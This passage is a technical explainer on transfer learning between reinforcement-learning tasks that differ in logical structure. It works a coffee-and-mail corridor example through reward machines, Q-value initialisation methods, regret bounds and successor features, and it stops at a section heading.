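# Transfer between reinforcement-learning tasks that differ in structure

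## What transfer is and how reinforcement-learning tasks can differ

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. The Go-playing program AlphaGo learned this way, and large language models are now partly trained this way too. An agent usually starts each task knowing nothing, which makes learning slow. Transfer learning is the attempt to speed it up by reusing something from tasks the agent has already solved.

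Most research on transfer concerns closely similar tasks, such as the same maze with its exit moved or the same robot on a rougher floor. Transfer is harder when the new task has a different logic. For example, an office robot that has learned to fetch coffee and mail may be told to fetch coffee or mail, to visit the same places in a new order, or to complete an errand with five steps instead of two. These changes can't be described by changing numbers in the original task, and much of the theory that justifies reusing what was learned no longer applies.

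### A corridor, a policy and its values

Formally, a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with mail in cell 0, a coffee machine in cell 5, and the office in cell 10. The agent starts in cell 3 and can step left or right. Completing the task gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

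A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. "Always step right" is a policy, and a good one if the task is to fetch coffee starting from cell 3. The discount factor here is 0.9. In the standard form used in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a reward on the first step counts in full, and a reward on step n is multiplied by 0.9 to the power n−1. From cell 3, the coffee is two steps away and worth 0.9, the mail is three steps away and worth 0.81, and the office is seven steps away and worth about 0.53.

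The value of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there onwards. The Q-value of an action in a state is the same quantity on condition that the agent takes that action first. When the task is coffee, stepping right from cell 3 has a Q-value of 0.9. Stepping left wastes two steps, so its Q-value is 0.9³, or 0.729. An agent that knows the best attainable Q-values needs nothing else, because it can simply take the action with the highest number. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which for a corridor without chance events reads

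Q(s, a) = r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward of the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Stepping right from cell 4 pays 1 and ends the episode, so stepping right from cell 3 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, turns the equation into a learning rule: after every step the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards the right-hand side. If the table of estimates begins at zero, knowledge of the reward creeps back from the goal one cell at a time. In a corridor this takes moments. In a large environment where reward is rare it can take millions of steps, and a table of good starting numbers looks very attractive.

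### Transfer, forwards and backwards

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, define transfer as using knowledge from one or more source tasks to learn a target task faster than the agent could without it. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as building a policy for the target task from both prior information and information learned in the target task. On their definition, ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent has no prior information.

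Zero-shot transfer is performance on the new task before any learning on it. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) also calls this "jumpstart". *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "zero-shot" strictly, allowing neither further training on the test tasks nor any data from them. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a later task, and backward transfer is the effect of later learning on an earlier task. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as backward transfer below zero. "Negative transfer" on its own usually means that reusing earlier learning leaves the agent worse off than learning the new task from scratch.

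The corridor shows how easily that can happen. An agent that has learned only to fetch mail steps left in every cell, so its zero-shot return on the coffee task is 0. Unless it sometimes tries other actions, it stays at the left end of the corridor forever. In *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, Nath, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) explain that this happens because old knowledge affects which actions the agent takes, and so which data it learns from. Where rewards are rare, the agent also gets little early evidence that the borrowed policy is harmful.

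In lifelong (or continual) reinforcement learning, an agent faces a sequence of tasks. Nath and colleagues use a common version in which the agent knows when one task ends and the next begins, can interact only with the current task, and trains on each for a fixed number of steps. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, regard such arrangements as conveniences for controlled study. An agent working in the real world would not be told that its task had changed, and it would not be reset to the start after a mistake.

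### What can change between one task and the next

Two tasks can differ in any component of the decision process. Taylor and Stone illustrate this with an underpowered car that must climb out of a valley. Another version of the task might have a stronger motor, a different start or goal, a reward that depends on the distance to the goal instead of a fixed penalty per step, or no "neutral" gear.

The mildest change to the corridor task is to the reward weights. Suppose that either coffee or mail completes the task, but the reward for mail is w instead of 1. Going left is then worth 0.81w and going right 0.9, so the best first step changes from right to left once w exceeds about 1.11. A change in the transition rules can also reverse the best first step. Suppose both rewards are 1, but the floor is slippery, so each step to the right fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was. The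 value of going right for coffee drops from 0.9 to about 0.74, while the value of going left for mail stays at 0.81, so the agent should now go left. The states and actions can change too. If someone extends the corridor to cell 15 or lets the agent jump two cells, the old table has no entries for the new cells or the new action.

Moving the coffee machine from cell 5 to cell 7 changes more than the reward. As Abel, Jinnai and colleagues (2018) show in *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, reaching a goal ends the episode, so moving the goal changes which cells are final and therefore changes the transition rules. A guarantee for tasks that differ only in reward does not necessarily cover tasks with different goal locations.

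The moved coffee machine is still a *parametric* difference, because the task keeps its form and a number changes. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, gives the example of reaching for a puck in various positions. The puck's position describes every version of this task, but no such number turns reaching for the puck into opening a window, which is a distinct task. In the experiments of *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, methods that train on many tasks to adapt quickly to new ones did better with parametric variation than with sets of distinct tasks.

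Two tasks differ *structurally* if they need different subgoals, combine them with different logic, or require the agent to reach them in a different order. The table lists four kinds of structural difference, with the shortest solution from cell 3. An event here is anything the agent can detect and a task description can include, such as picking up the coffee.

| What changes | Old task | New task |
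|---|---|---|
| The connective | Coffee and mail: 7 steps, value 0.531 | Coffee or mail: 2 steps, value 0.9 |
| The order | Coffee, then mail: 7 steps, value 0.531 | Mail, then coffee: 8 steps, value 0.478 |
| The length of the chain | Coffee, then mail: 7 steps, value 0.531 | Coffee, then mail, then office: 17 steps, value 0.185 |
| The primitive events | Coffee: 2 steps, value 0.9 | Visit a new printer in cell 8: 5 steps, value 0.656 |

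These changes affect different parts of what the agent has learned. In this corridor, an empty-handed agent should walk to the nearer of the two items in both the "and" task and the "or" task, so a policy learned on "and" still works on "or". Its values, however, are too low by a constant factor of 0.9⁵, about 0.59, because "and" always takes five more steps. An agent moving from "or" to "and" hasn't learned the second half of the task, since all its earlier episodes ended at the first pickup. Reversing the order makes the agent's first step wrong. Lengthening the chain leaves the first seven steps unchanged but moves the reward ten steps further away. With the printer, the agent may have walked through cell 8 many times on its way to the office, but no earlier task rewarded a visit there, so it has no solved subtask to build on.

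Classifying by component misses most of this. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorts approaches by which part of the decision process varies. Under this scheme, a rise in the price of mail and a switch from "and" to "or" can both count as changes of reward, although the old agent needs quite different repairs for each.

### Why "coffee and mail" needs memory

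An agent in cell 3 with the task "coffee and mail" should step right if its hands are empty, because the task takes seven steps if it fetches the coffee first and eight if it fetches the mail first. If it already holds the coffee, it should step left, towards the mail, which is now worth 0.81. The correct action in the same cell therefore depends on what the agent is holding. The reward does too, since arriving in cell 0 gives a reward of 1 to an agent with coffee and nothing to an agent without it.

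No policy that always takes the same action in a given cell can complete this task. To collect both items, the agent must leave cell 3 once to the right and once to the left, and a policy with a fixed action there can only do one of these. An agent that chose between left and right at random in cell 3 would eventually succeed, but slowly.

Rewards of this kind, which depend on the history and not only on the present step, are *non-Markovian*. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeWorld, a 12-by-9 grid that many studies of logical tasks use. The agent must get coffee and then go to the office. It receives a reward of 1 if it steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back and walks down two cells to the office. If it walks straight down from the same starting cell, it reaches the same office but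 receives no reward.

The remedy is to give the agent a record of its progress. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this with a reward machine, a small state machine that changes state when an event occurs and determines the reward at each stage. For "coffee and mail" the machine needs three states before the end: nothing collected, coffee only, and mail only. Pairing these with the eleven cells gives 33 combined states. The reward then depends only on the present step, so ordinary Q-learning works again.

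The remedy has two limits. A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot keep a count that may grow without bound. It also relies on a detector that identifies events correctly. Parac and colleagues study detectors that make mistakes, and their agent keeps a probability distribution over the machine's states instead of tracking a single state.

### One pool of tasks, or a list that someone wrote

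The reward machine for "coffee or mail" needs no memory, because the first pickup ends the task. Changing the connective therefore reduces the number of combined states from 33 to 11, which violates an assumption behind much of the theory of lifelong learning. As Abel and colleagues state it, the state set S and the action set A are fixed. A distribution D over quadruples (R, T, H, ρ₀) is also fixed but unknown to the agent, where R is a reward function, T is a transition function, H is a number of steps, and ρ₀ is a probability distribution over starting states. The agent repeatedly samples a quadruple from D and interacts with the resulting task for H steps.

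A *shared task distribution* assumes that all tasks have the same states and actions, that the pool of tasks never changes, and that each task is drawn independently of earlier ones. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (2021) relaxes the last assumption and lets the next task depend on the history of tasks. A shared distribution fits parametric families best. In *Model-based Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Exploration* (2022), for example, a parameter hidden from the agent generates the whole family of tasks.

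These assumptions let an agent use past tasks as evidence about future ones. If the pool of tasks never changes, the agent will eventually meet every task with a reasonable probability, and it will then know what any later task can require. Abel and colleagues derive a guarantee of this kind, in which the number of tasks the agent must see first depends on the probability of the rarest one.

A person writes a list of logical tasks instead of sampling them from a distribution. They might write "coffee and mail", see the agent master it, and then write "coffee or mail". *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses this pair to question the sampling assumption. The person may well pick each new task because it is harder than the last, so the tasks are not independent either.

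Any list of tasks can be made to fit some distribution D if the state set includes every memory that any formula could need and D ranges over all formulas. But logical formulas can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many tasks, and no distribution can give every task at least some fixed positive probability. The number of tasks the agent must see before the guarantee holds then has no upper bound. Restricting D to two-step formulas restores the minimum probability but excludes three-step tasks, which users may also request.

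Researchers often call tasks from outside the pool "out of distribution", a label that gives almost no information about how a task differs. For an agent trained only on "coffee and mail", it covers a coffee machine in cell 7, the switch to "or", the three-step chain and the printer, though the old policy is nearly right for some of these and useless for others. Kirk and colleagues argue that generalisation is a class of problems, and that promising to improve it without further assumptions is underspecified, since a gain in one setting could be a loss in another. They borrow two terms from research on language. *Systematicity* is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, and *productivity* is the ability to handle longer sequences than those seen in training. A changed connective or a new order tests systematicity, and a longer chain tests productivity. The printer tests neither, because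 it is not one of the known parts.

Experiments can vary such differences separately. Seth and colleagues built Banyan, a grid world in which the agent must combine or transform objects to make a goal object. They vary the map, the identities of the objects, and the tree that determines which intermediate objects the agent must make and in what order. A new tree is the strongest test of the three because it changes the agent's plan, while a new map changes only the route the agent walks and new objects leave the plan unchanged.

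### What there is to carry over

Someone with a trained agent and a new task can train from scratch or reuse some of what the agent learned. The old table of Q-values can be a starting point for further learning, or the agent can follow the old policy some of the time while it learns. Solved subtasks, such as "go to the coffee" and "go to the mail", remain useful when the instruction that joined them has changed. If a neural network stores the policy, one can also keep its weights and continue training.

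Taylor and Stone expect that the kind of knowledge worth transferring depends on how similar the tasks are. Low-level knowledge, such as the expected result of an action in a particular place, may transfer between closely related tasks, while higher-level concepts may transfer between less similar ones. They write that an agent working without human help would have to select a suitable earlier task, work out how it relates to the new one, and transfer the knowledge. In 2009 they knew of no method that did all of this robustly, and none that could guarantee the earlier task would be useful.

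Reusing earlier policies can help or hinder learning. In experiments from 2026, Nath and colleagues tested a method that measures how similar the current task is to each earlier one and reuses only the policies that seem relevant. On a set of decision-tree tasks with rare rewards, its average score over training was 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.22 for learning from scratch. On a set of grid-navigation tasks, the scores were 0.73 and 0.23. Two other reuse methods had negative forward transfer on the navigation tasks.

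## Starting a new task from old value estimates

The easiest thing to carry over is the table of Q-values itself, so that numbers from an earlier task stand in for the usual zeros. Q-learning's update of an entry, written out in full, is:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves an entry towards the latest evidence. With α = 0.1, the starting value still has about a third of its weight after ten updates. Starting values fade, but only in entries that the agent visits, and the agent chooses its actions by comparing those same values.

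### Why a low estimate does more harm than a high one

*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng et al., 2020) gives an example with one state and two actions. Going left gives a reward of 0.1 and going right gives 1. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate starts with both estimates at zero, so its first choice is random. Half of such agents go left first, which raises that estimate above zero while the other stays at zero, so they go left forever and never find the better action.

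Now suppose both estimates start at 2, which is too high, and α is 0.5. If the agent goes left first, the estimate for left falls to 1.05. The agent then goes right until the estimate for right has dropped to 1.03. It tries left once more, which lowers the estimate for left to 0.575, and from then on it always goes right, having wasted two steps on left.

The agent corrects an estimate that is too high by trying the action and seeing a lower return, but it passes over actions whose estimates are too low and so never collects the evidence that would raise them. Deliberately starting with high estimates is called optimistic initialisation. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) cites a proof that Q-learning reaches a near-optimal solution if the starting values are high enough, but notes that values far above the truth take a long time to come down. For example, with a discount of 0.9 and rewards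 of at most 1, no value can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, an estimate that starts at 10 and should be 0 needs 22 updates to fall below 1, even if the agent already has the right values for the next cell.

Most agents also take occasional random actions, which help some of them correct estimates that are too low, though perhaps not soon. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues, 2020) describes a passage of k cells that ends in a fork. The old task gave a reward at the end of the upper branch, and the new one gives it at the end of the lower branch. An agent with copied Q-values walks to the fork and takes the upper branch. It goes down only once its estimate for "up" has fallen below its estimate for "down", or when it takes a random step down. The wait for either event grows with k, which can be arbitrarily large.

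Neural networks make optimism harder. Rashid and colleagues point out that the usual ways of setting a network's initial weights give outputs near zero, which is the lowest possible value when no reward is negative. One can raise all the outputs at the start, but training on a few states soon changes the outputs for states the agent has never seen. Their remedy keeps the optimism outside the network. The agent compares

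Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M,

where N counts how often it has taken the action in that state, and C and M are constants. An untried action gets the full bonus C whatever the network's output. The method works with any starting values, including borrowed ones. In tasks with rare rewards it beat an otherwise similar learner that added a bonus only to the rewards.

### Which estimates have to be high

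Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, treat old Q-values as predictions that may be unreliable. They require only that, in each state, the estimate for the best action is at least that action's true value. Predictions with this property are a *distillation* of the true values. The estimates for bad actions can be far too low without doing harm.

Golowich and Moitra measure how well an agent learns by its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. In the standard analysis, regret over T steps grows with √(SAT), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. If the old values are a distillation, their algorithm replaces SA in this expression with the number of misleading entries, those whose estimate exceeds the best value attainable from that state. If forty of a table's ten thousand entries are misleading,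 regret is then about the same as for a problem with forty entries.

When the condition fails, the result can be as bad as in the two-action example. If every estimate is exact except that of the best action, which is far too low, the agent picks the second-best action forever and its regret grows in proportion to T. Golowich and Moitra therefore use the first share λ of the steps for ordinary exploration. With arbitrary predictions, regret then grows with √(SAT/λ). With a distillation, it grows with √(λSAT) plus a term for the misleading entries. Both expressions omit logarithms and factors for the length of an episode. A larger λ gives more protection from bad predictions but reduces the gain from good ones.

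*The Effect of Q-function Reuse on the Total Regret* (2021) analyses the most favourable case, in which the agent starts with the exact optimal value in every entry of its Q-function except one, which starts at the maximum. Regret then does not depend on the number of states or actions.

### The maximum over earlier tasks

An agent that starts every entry at the ceiling is safe but gets nothing from its past. Abel and colleagues look for the lowest starting values that are still high enough for any task in the pool. If the agent knew every task, the answer would be the largest optimal Q-value that any of them assigns to the entry. Since it doesn't, their method, MaxQInit, takes the maximum over the tasks solved so far:

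start(s, a) = the largest Q(s, a) learned on any earlier task.

Old value estimates can supply the starting values for learners with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which limits, with high probability, how many clearly suboptimal steps the agent takes. One such learner, R-Max, treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it gave the maximum reward. Its limit is proportional to the number of state-action pairs whose starting value is at least the true value of the state, minus a small tolerance. The agent need not explore pairs that start below this threshold. The guarantee holds only if no pair's starting value is below that pair's own true value.

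How many tasks must the agent see first? A task with probability p is missing from t independent draws with probability (1 − p)^t. To push this below a chosen risk δ, the agent needs

t ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the rarest task. With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 this gives 58.4, so 59 tasks. Until then the agent starts every task at the ceiling.

The number of sampled tasks that Abel and colleagues give is too small for their theorem. The theorem covers all entries at once, but the proof only bounds the chance of missing one particular task, and different entries may get their maximum from different tasks. Suppose there are twenty tasks, each with probability 0.05. After 59 draws, any given task has appeared with probability 95%, but the chance that all twenty have appeared is only about 34%. Brunskill and Li (2015), in *The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application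 to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, provide a formula that covers all tasks together, (1/p) × ln(1/(pδ)), which gives 120 draws for this example.

In practice, fewer tasks may be enough. Abel and colleagues tested the method on an 11-by-11 grid where the goal moved among a few cells. Q-learning that started from the maximum beat Q-learning that started from the ceiling. It also beat Q-learning that started from the optimal values of an "average" task, although those values give the best single policy for an agent that cannot learn. In another test with 21 possible goals, the method already helped after 20 sampled tasks. All these tasks differed only in the position of one goal, and the agent had a fair chance of meeting each goal beforehand.

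### A goal that was never in the pool

If p is zero, ln(1 − p) is zero too, and no number of draws is enough. Suppose that an agent in the corridor has solved "coffee" and "mail", practising each from every cell so that both tables are exact. Its new task is to reach the office, in cell 10. In cell 9, one step short of the goal, its numbers are these:

| Values in cell 9 | Step left | Step right |
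|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| Mail | 0.430 | 0.349 |
| Maximum of the two | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| Office (true values) | 0.810 | 1 |

The agent turns away from the goal. Stepping right has an estimate of 0.59, the value of touching the end wall and walking back for coffee. The maximum is also too low for stepping right in cells 7 and 8.

Less practice would have made the agent safer here. If it had always started in cell 3, it would never have gone past the coffee machine while learning "coffee", because reaching the machine ends the episode. Abel and colleagues leave rarely visited entries at the ceiling, so the maximum for cell 9 would have stayed high.

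How long the agent keeps turning away from the office depends on what other rewards it can get. In the plain office task, only the office gives a reward. Each fruitless walk lowers the estimates along the way, and after enough steps the estimate for "left" in cell 9 falls below 0.59 and the agent goes right. Now suppose the new task also ends with a reward of 0.9 if the agent fetches coffee. Going left from cell 9 to the coffee gives a return of 0.656, so the estimate for "left" falls from 0.729 only to 0.656. This is still above 0.59, so an agent that starts its episodes in cell 9 and never acts at random will not discover the office. A low estimate does lasting harm when it is below the return the agent actually gets by following its other estimates.

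For logical tasks, one can often tell in advance whether the old values will be too high or too low. If every way of finishing the new task also finishes the old one, the new values cannot be higher than the old. The values for "coffee" are therefore safe starting values for "coffee and mail" as long as the agent is empty-handed. For example, the value of stepping right from cell 3 starts at 0.9, and its true value is 0.531. Going from "coffee and mail" to "coffee or mail" gives starting values that are too low, but this does no harm in this corridor because the old policy still works. An agent that can read the new task's formula may also combine old values to match it before it starts.

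Knowing where the new goal is helps too. *On Mechanisms for Transfer using Landmark Value Functions* (Denis, 2019) considers tasks that share a floor plan and differ only in the goal, with a penalty of 1 per step, so that a value is a count of steps. By the triangle inequality, the old counts then give upper and lower limits on the new ones. In the corridor, where the agent can retrace every step, cell 9 is four steps from the coffee and the office is five, so the office is at least one step from cell 9. Cell 8 is three steps from the coffee, so the office is at least two steps from there. Stepping right is therefore worth at most 1 and stepping left at most 0.81, which are the true values. The agent gets these limits from the same table of coffee values that misled it when it took the maximum. Denis uses such limits to rule out actions that no optimal policy could take. The calculation needs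 a single goal cell, so it does not apply to "mail, then coffee".

### Measuring the distance between two tasks

MaxQInit takes no account of how the new task resembles the old ones. Lecarpentier and colleagues start from the idea that similar tasks should have similar values, and make it exact. For an old task and a new one with the same states and actions, they first measure how much a single action differs:

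D(s, a) = |R − R̄| + 0.9 × Σ V̄(s′) × |T(s′) − T̄(s′)|.

R is the reward and T(s′) the probability of landing in state s′. The bar marks the old task, and V̄ is the old task's best value. A difference in where an action leads thus counts for more if the places concerned were valuable. Differences further along also matter, so the full distance adds them up, discounted:

d(s, a) = D(s, a) + 0.9 × Σ T(s′) × max d(s′, a′).

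The optimal Q-values of the two tasks then differ by at most d(s, a). The proof computes both sets of values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly and shows that the gap stays within d at every round. One can also calculate d with the two tasks swapped and use the smaller result. The paper's title refers to Lipschitz continuity, which means that a function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

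The old Q-value plus the distance is therefore never below the new Q-value, so it is a safe starting value. Suppose the old task gave a reward of 0.9 for mail and the new one gives 1. The rewards on the last step differ by 0.1. Two steps earlier, in cell 3, the distance for stepping left is 0.081 and the old value is 0.729. Their sum is 0.81, which is exactly the new value.

For "coffee" and "office" in cell 9, stepping right gives a reward of 1 in the new task and 0 in the old one, so the distance is at least 1 and the starting value is at least 1.59. No corridor task has a value above 1. When tasks are far apart, the old value plus the distance exceeds this maximum, so the agent starts from the maximum instead and learns as if it had no earlier experience. Moving the coffee machine by one cell has the same effect for the steps right beside it, because the method compares rewards cell by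 cell and ignores how close the old and new goals are.

An agent facing a new task doesn't know its rewards and transitions, so it can't calculate d exactly. Lipschitz RMax instead assumes that the tasks differ as much as possible wherever the agent has not explored, and it tightens this bound on d as data comes in. If someone knows that the tasks never differ by more than some amount, they can supply that limit, and the old values then help much earlier. The limit must also hold for future tasks, though, and a task defined by a new logical formula could exceed it.

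With high probability the starting values are never too low, so the limit on suboptimal steps is no worse than for R-Max without transfer. Lecarpentier and colleagues describe this as a guarantee against negative transfer. The guarantee compares worst cases, and its baseline is R-Max, which explores very thoroughly. Some other learner, starting from scratch, could still be faster on a given task.

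The main experiment with Lipschitz RMax used an 11-by-11 grid with three goal cells in one corner. Each task had its own rewards, between 0.8 and 1, and its own probability of slipping, up to 0.1. The agent faced 15 tasks drawn from a set of five. Lipschitz RMax benefited from transfer starting with the second task, while MaxQInit benefited only from the twelfth. An algorithm that used the lower of their two starting values did best, and Lipschitz RMax never did worse than plain R-Max. The tasks differed only slightly in their parameters, so d was small.

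### Sequences that nobody draws at random

In *Sample Complexity of Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Brunskill and Li (2013) proved that transfer reduces exploration when each task is drawn independently from a finite set, and that in the worst case it requires about as much exploration as learning each task alone. Their 2015 paper drops the assumption of random draws and allows an adversary to choose the order of the tasks, so a new task may first appear after the agent has stopped looking for new ones.

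They model the agent's dilemma on the coupon-collector problem, in which someone draws coupons until every type has turned up. In their version, the collector must decide whether to inspect each coupon before seeing it. Inspecting corresponds to exploring a task in full, and skipping to assuming that the task is familiar and only working out which one it is. The loss is smallest when the agent skips a familiar task and largest when it skips a new one, but the agent cannot tell beforehand which kind it has.

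Brunskill and Li's algorithm inspects task number t with probability 1/√t, so it inspects about 19 of the first hundred tasks on average. Compared with a collector who always knows whether a coupon is new, its extra loss over T tasks grows with √T, so the extra loss per task shrinks towards zero. They also show that no algorithm can achieve slower growth than √T in general.

There is a reason to decide before seeing any data. Brunskill and Li point out that an agent that starts on the old assumption, planning to switch once something looks wrong, may never see anything wrong. Suppose the old task gave a reward of 0.5 for coffee, and the new one can be completed with either coffee for 0.5 or mail for 1. An agent that assumes this is the old task walks right from cell 3, receives the 0.5 it expected, and has no reason ever to go left.

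An experiment in a 5-by-5 grid compared this algorithm with one that explores every task fully at first and then stops. The adversary withheld a fourth task until the second algorithm had stopped exploring. In that task an old policy still earned about as much as before, but another corner gave a higher reward. The algorithm that kept inspecting eventually found the better corner, while the other found it only when it happened to pass by. In a simulation of a robot working with four types of human partner, one of them rare, the algorithm that kept inspecting earned about 1.4% more reward over 80 tasks. The explore-first algorithm did better late in the run, after it had finished exploring.

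The theorem still requires a finite set of tasks with the same states and actions, a way to get from any state to any other, and enough steps in each task to explore it fully. It also requires tasks to repeat. If a person keeps writing new formulas, every coupon is new and the ideal collector inspects all of them. An agent that inspects less and less often then makes the worst mistake, skipping a new coupon, more and more often.

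### Reusing recorded steps instead of values

Chai, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, study the records of individual steps from which an agent estimates its values. They assume a small set of records from the new task and larger sets from related tasks, all with the same states and actions. They describe similarity by the reward gap, which is the difference between an action's rewards in the new and old tasks, and by the ratio between the probabilities of the same transition in the two tasks. That ratio may equal 1 everywhere, be simple enough to estimate, or be so irregular that the old transitions are of no use.

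Simply adding the old records to the new ones fails. In one record from the coffee task, the agent stepped left from cell 9, got no reward and arrived in cell 8. Ordinary Q-learning would score this step as 0.9 times the coffee value of cell 8, which gives 0.729. This score is wrong for the office task, even if the floors and the reward for that step are identical, because it includes the value of fetching coffee later. Chai and colleagues keep the recorded reward and transition but use the new task's value for the next state, weighted by the transition ratio. The office value of cell 8 is 0.9, so the record now gives the correct score of 0.81. They compute the new task's values backwards from the last step of an episode, so better estimates for late steps improve the scores of earlier ones.

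After this correction, only the reward gap is left, and the agent has to learn it from the new task's records. A gap that is zero nearly everywhere, like the one between "coffee" and "office", might be easy to learn, but only if those records include someone reaching the office. The ratio can cause problems even when the floor is unchanged. Fetching coffee ended the old task, so its records contain no step out of cell 5, and the agent has to use new data to learn the way from there to the office.

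## Choosing among policies learned on earlier tasks

In the office task, the old Q-values were misleading because they measured what each action was worth for fetching coffee. The policy behind those values is easier to reuse, because an agent can work out how well a policy such as "walk to the coffee machine" would do under any reward function. If the agent has kept several policies, it can compare how well they would do in the new task and use that to choose actions before learning anything new.

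### Generalised policy improvement

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call this method generalised policy improvement. The agent first evaluates every stored policy on the new task. For policy number i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows that policy from then on. In each state, the agent then takes the action that has the highest value under any of the policies:

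π(s) = the action a with the largest maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

If the evaluations are exact, following this rule from any state gives an expected return at least as high as that of the best stored policy. An agent that makes one choice by the rule, then follows the policy that supplied the highest value until the episode ends, has an expected return equal to that value. If it makes another choice by the rule before settling on a stored policy, its expected return cannot fall, because continuing with the same policy is one of the options the rule compares. The same holds for every further choice, and so for an agent that always follows the rule.

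If the evaluations may be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount of 0.9 this is 20ε. No return in the corridor exceeds 1, so errors of 0.05 make the guarantee uninformative there. Taking a maximum also favours overestimates, because a single value that is far too high determines the action. When the evaluations are exact, adding a policy to the library can only raise the guaranteed minimum. The return the agent earns can still fall, because the new policy may lead it off a better route that the rule had formed by combining the others.

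### Successor features

Evaluating each stored policy by trial and error would defeat the purpose, since the agent could spend the same effort on learning the new task. Barreto and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features:

r = φ₁ × w₁ + φ₂ × w₂ + …

The features φ describe what happens in the step and are the same in every task. The weights w set how much reward each feature gives in a particular task. In the corridor, φ₁ is 1 on the step when the agent picks up the coffee and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ is defined the same way for the mail. The first pickup ends the episode. The coffee task has weights (1, 0) and the mail task has weights (0, 1).

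The *successor features* of a policy, written ψ(s, a), are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows the policy. An agent that steps right from cell 3 and follows the coffee policy picks up the coffee on its second step, so ψ is (0.9, 0). The weights are the same at every step, so one can take them outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = ψ₁ × w₁ + ψ₂ × w₂ + …

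Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which features replace rewards, so an agent can learn them much as it learns Q-values. They generalise Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which gives every state its own feature and so counts discounted future visits to each state.

Now suppose that coffee is worth 0.5 and mail is worth 1. From cell 3 the agent multiplies and adds:

| First step, then policy | Successor features (coffee, mail) | Value in the new task |
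|---|---|---|
| Right, then coffee | (0.9, 0) | 0.45 |
| Left, then coffee | (0.729, 0) | 0.365 |
| Left, then mail | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 |
| Right, then mail | (0, 0.656) | 0.656 |

The coffee policy scores 0.45 and the mail policy 0.81, so the agent goes left without any new learning. It does need the weights, however. If they aren't given, it can estimate them by regression from the rewards it observes, but only after it has picked up each item at least once.

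The rule can also produce behaviour found in neither stored policy. Suppose each item gives a reward of −1, so the weights are (−1, −1). In cell 3 the highest-valued option is to step right and then head for the mail, worth −0.656. In cell 4 it is to step left and then head for the mail, worth −0.729. Because the agent chooses again at every step, it moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever and never collects an item, which gives the best possible return, 0.

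### The performance bound

Barreto and colleagues also limit how far the rule can fall short of the best possible policy for a new task with weights w:

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

Here ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the weights of the new task and those of stored task j, and the minimum picks the nearest stored task. φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector on any step, and multiplying by it converts a difference in weights into the largest difference in reward that one step can produce. The evaluation error is ε, as before. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the discounted differences over all later steps. The factor of 2 is needed because the new task's best policy may earn more under the new weights than under the old ones, while the stored policy may earn less.

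For weights (0.5, 1), the nearest stored task is mail, at a distance of 0.5, so the bound allows a loss of 10, but the actual loss is zero. The bound falls below 1, the highest return in this corridor, only when the distance is under 0.05. Keeping every pair of weights between 0 and 1 that close to a stored task would take at least 128 stored policies, although the coffee and mail policies are enough for all of these weights. The bound explains why a task with similar weights is a good source, but it is a poor guide to how many policies to store.

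In the 2016 experiments, where tasks differed only in their reward weights, transfer worked much better than the bound guarantees. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting objects of three classes on its way to a goal, and the value of each class changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such tasks, successor features achieved more than twice the average return of probabilistic policy reuse, an older method that also uses stored policies. Probabilistic policy reuse achieved about twice the return of Q-learning. With a simulated robot arm, training on four target positions also improved performance on eight positions that the agent had never practised.

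### Why "fetch both" does not fit

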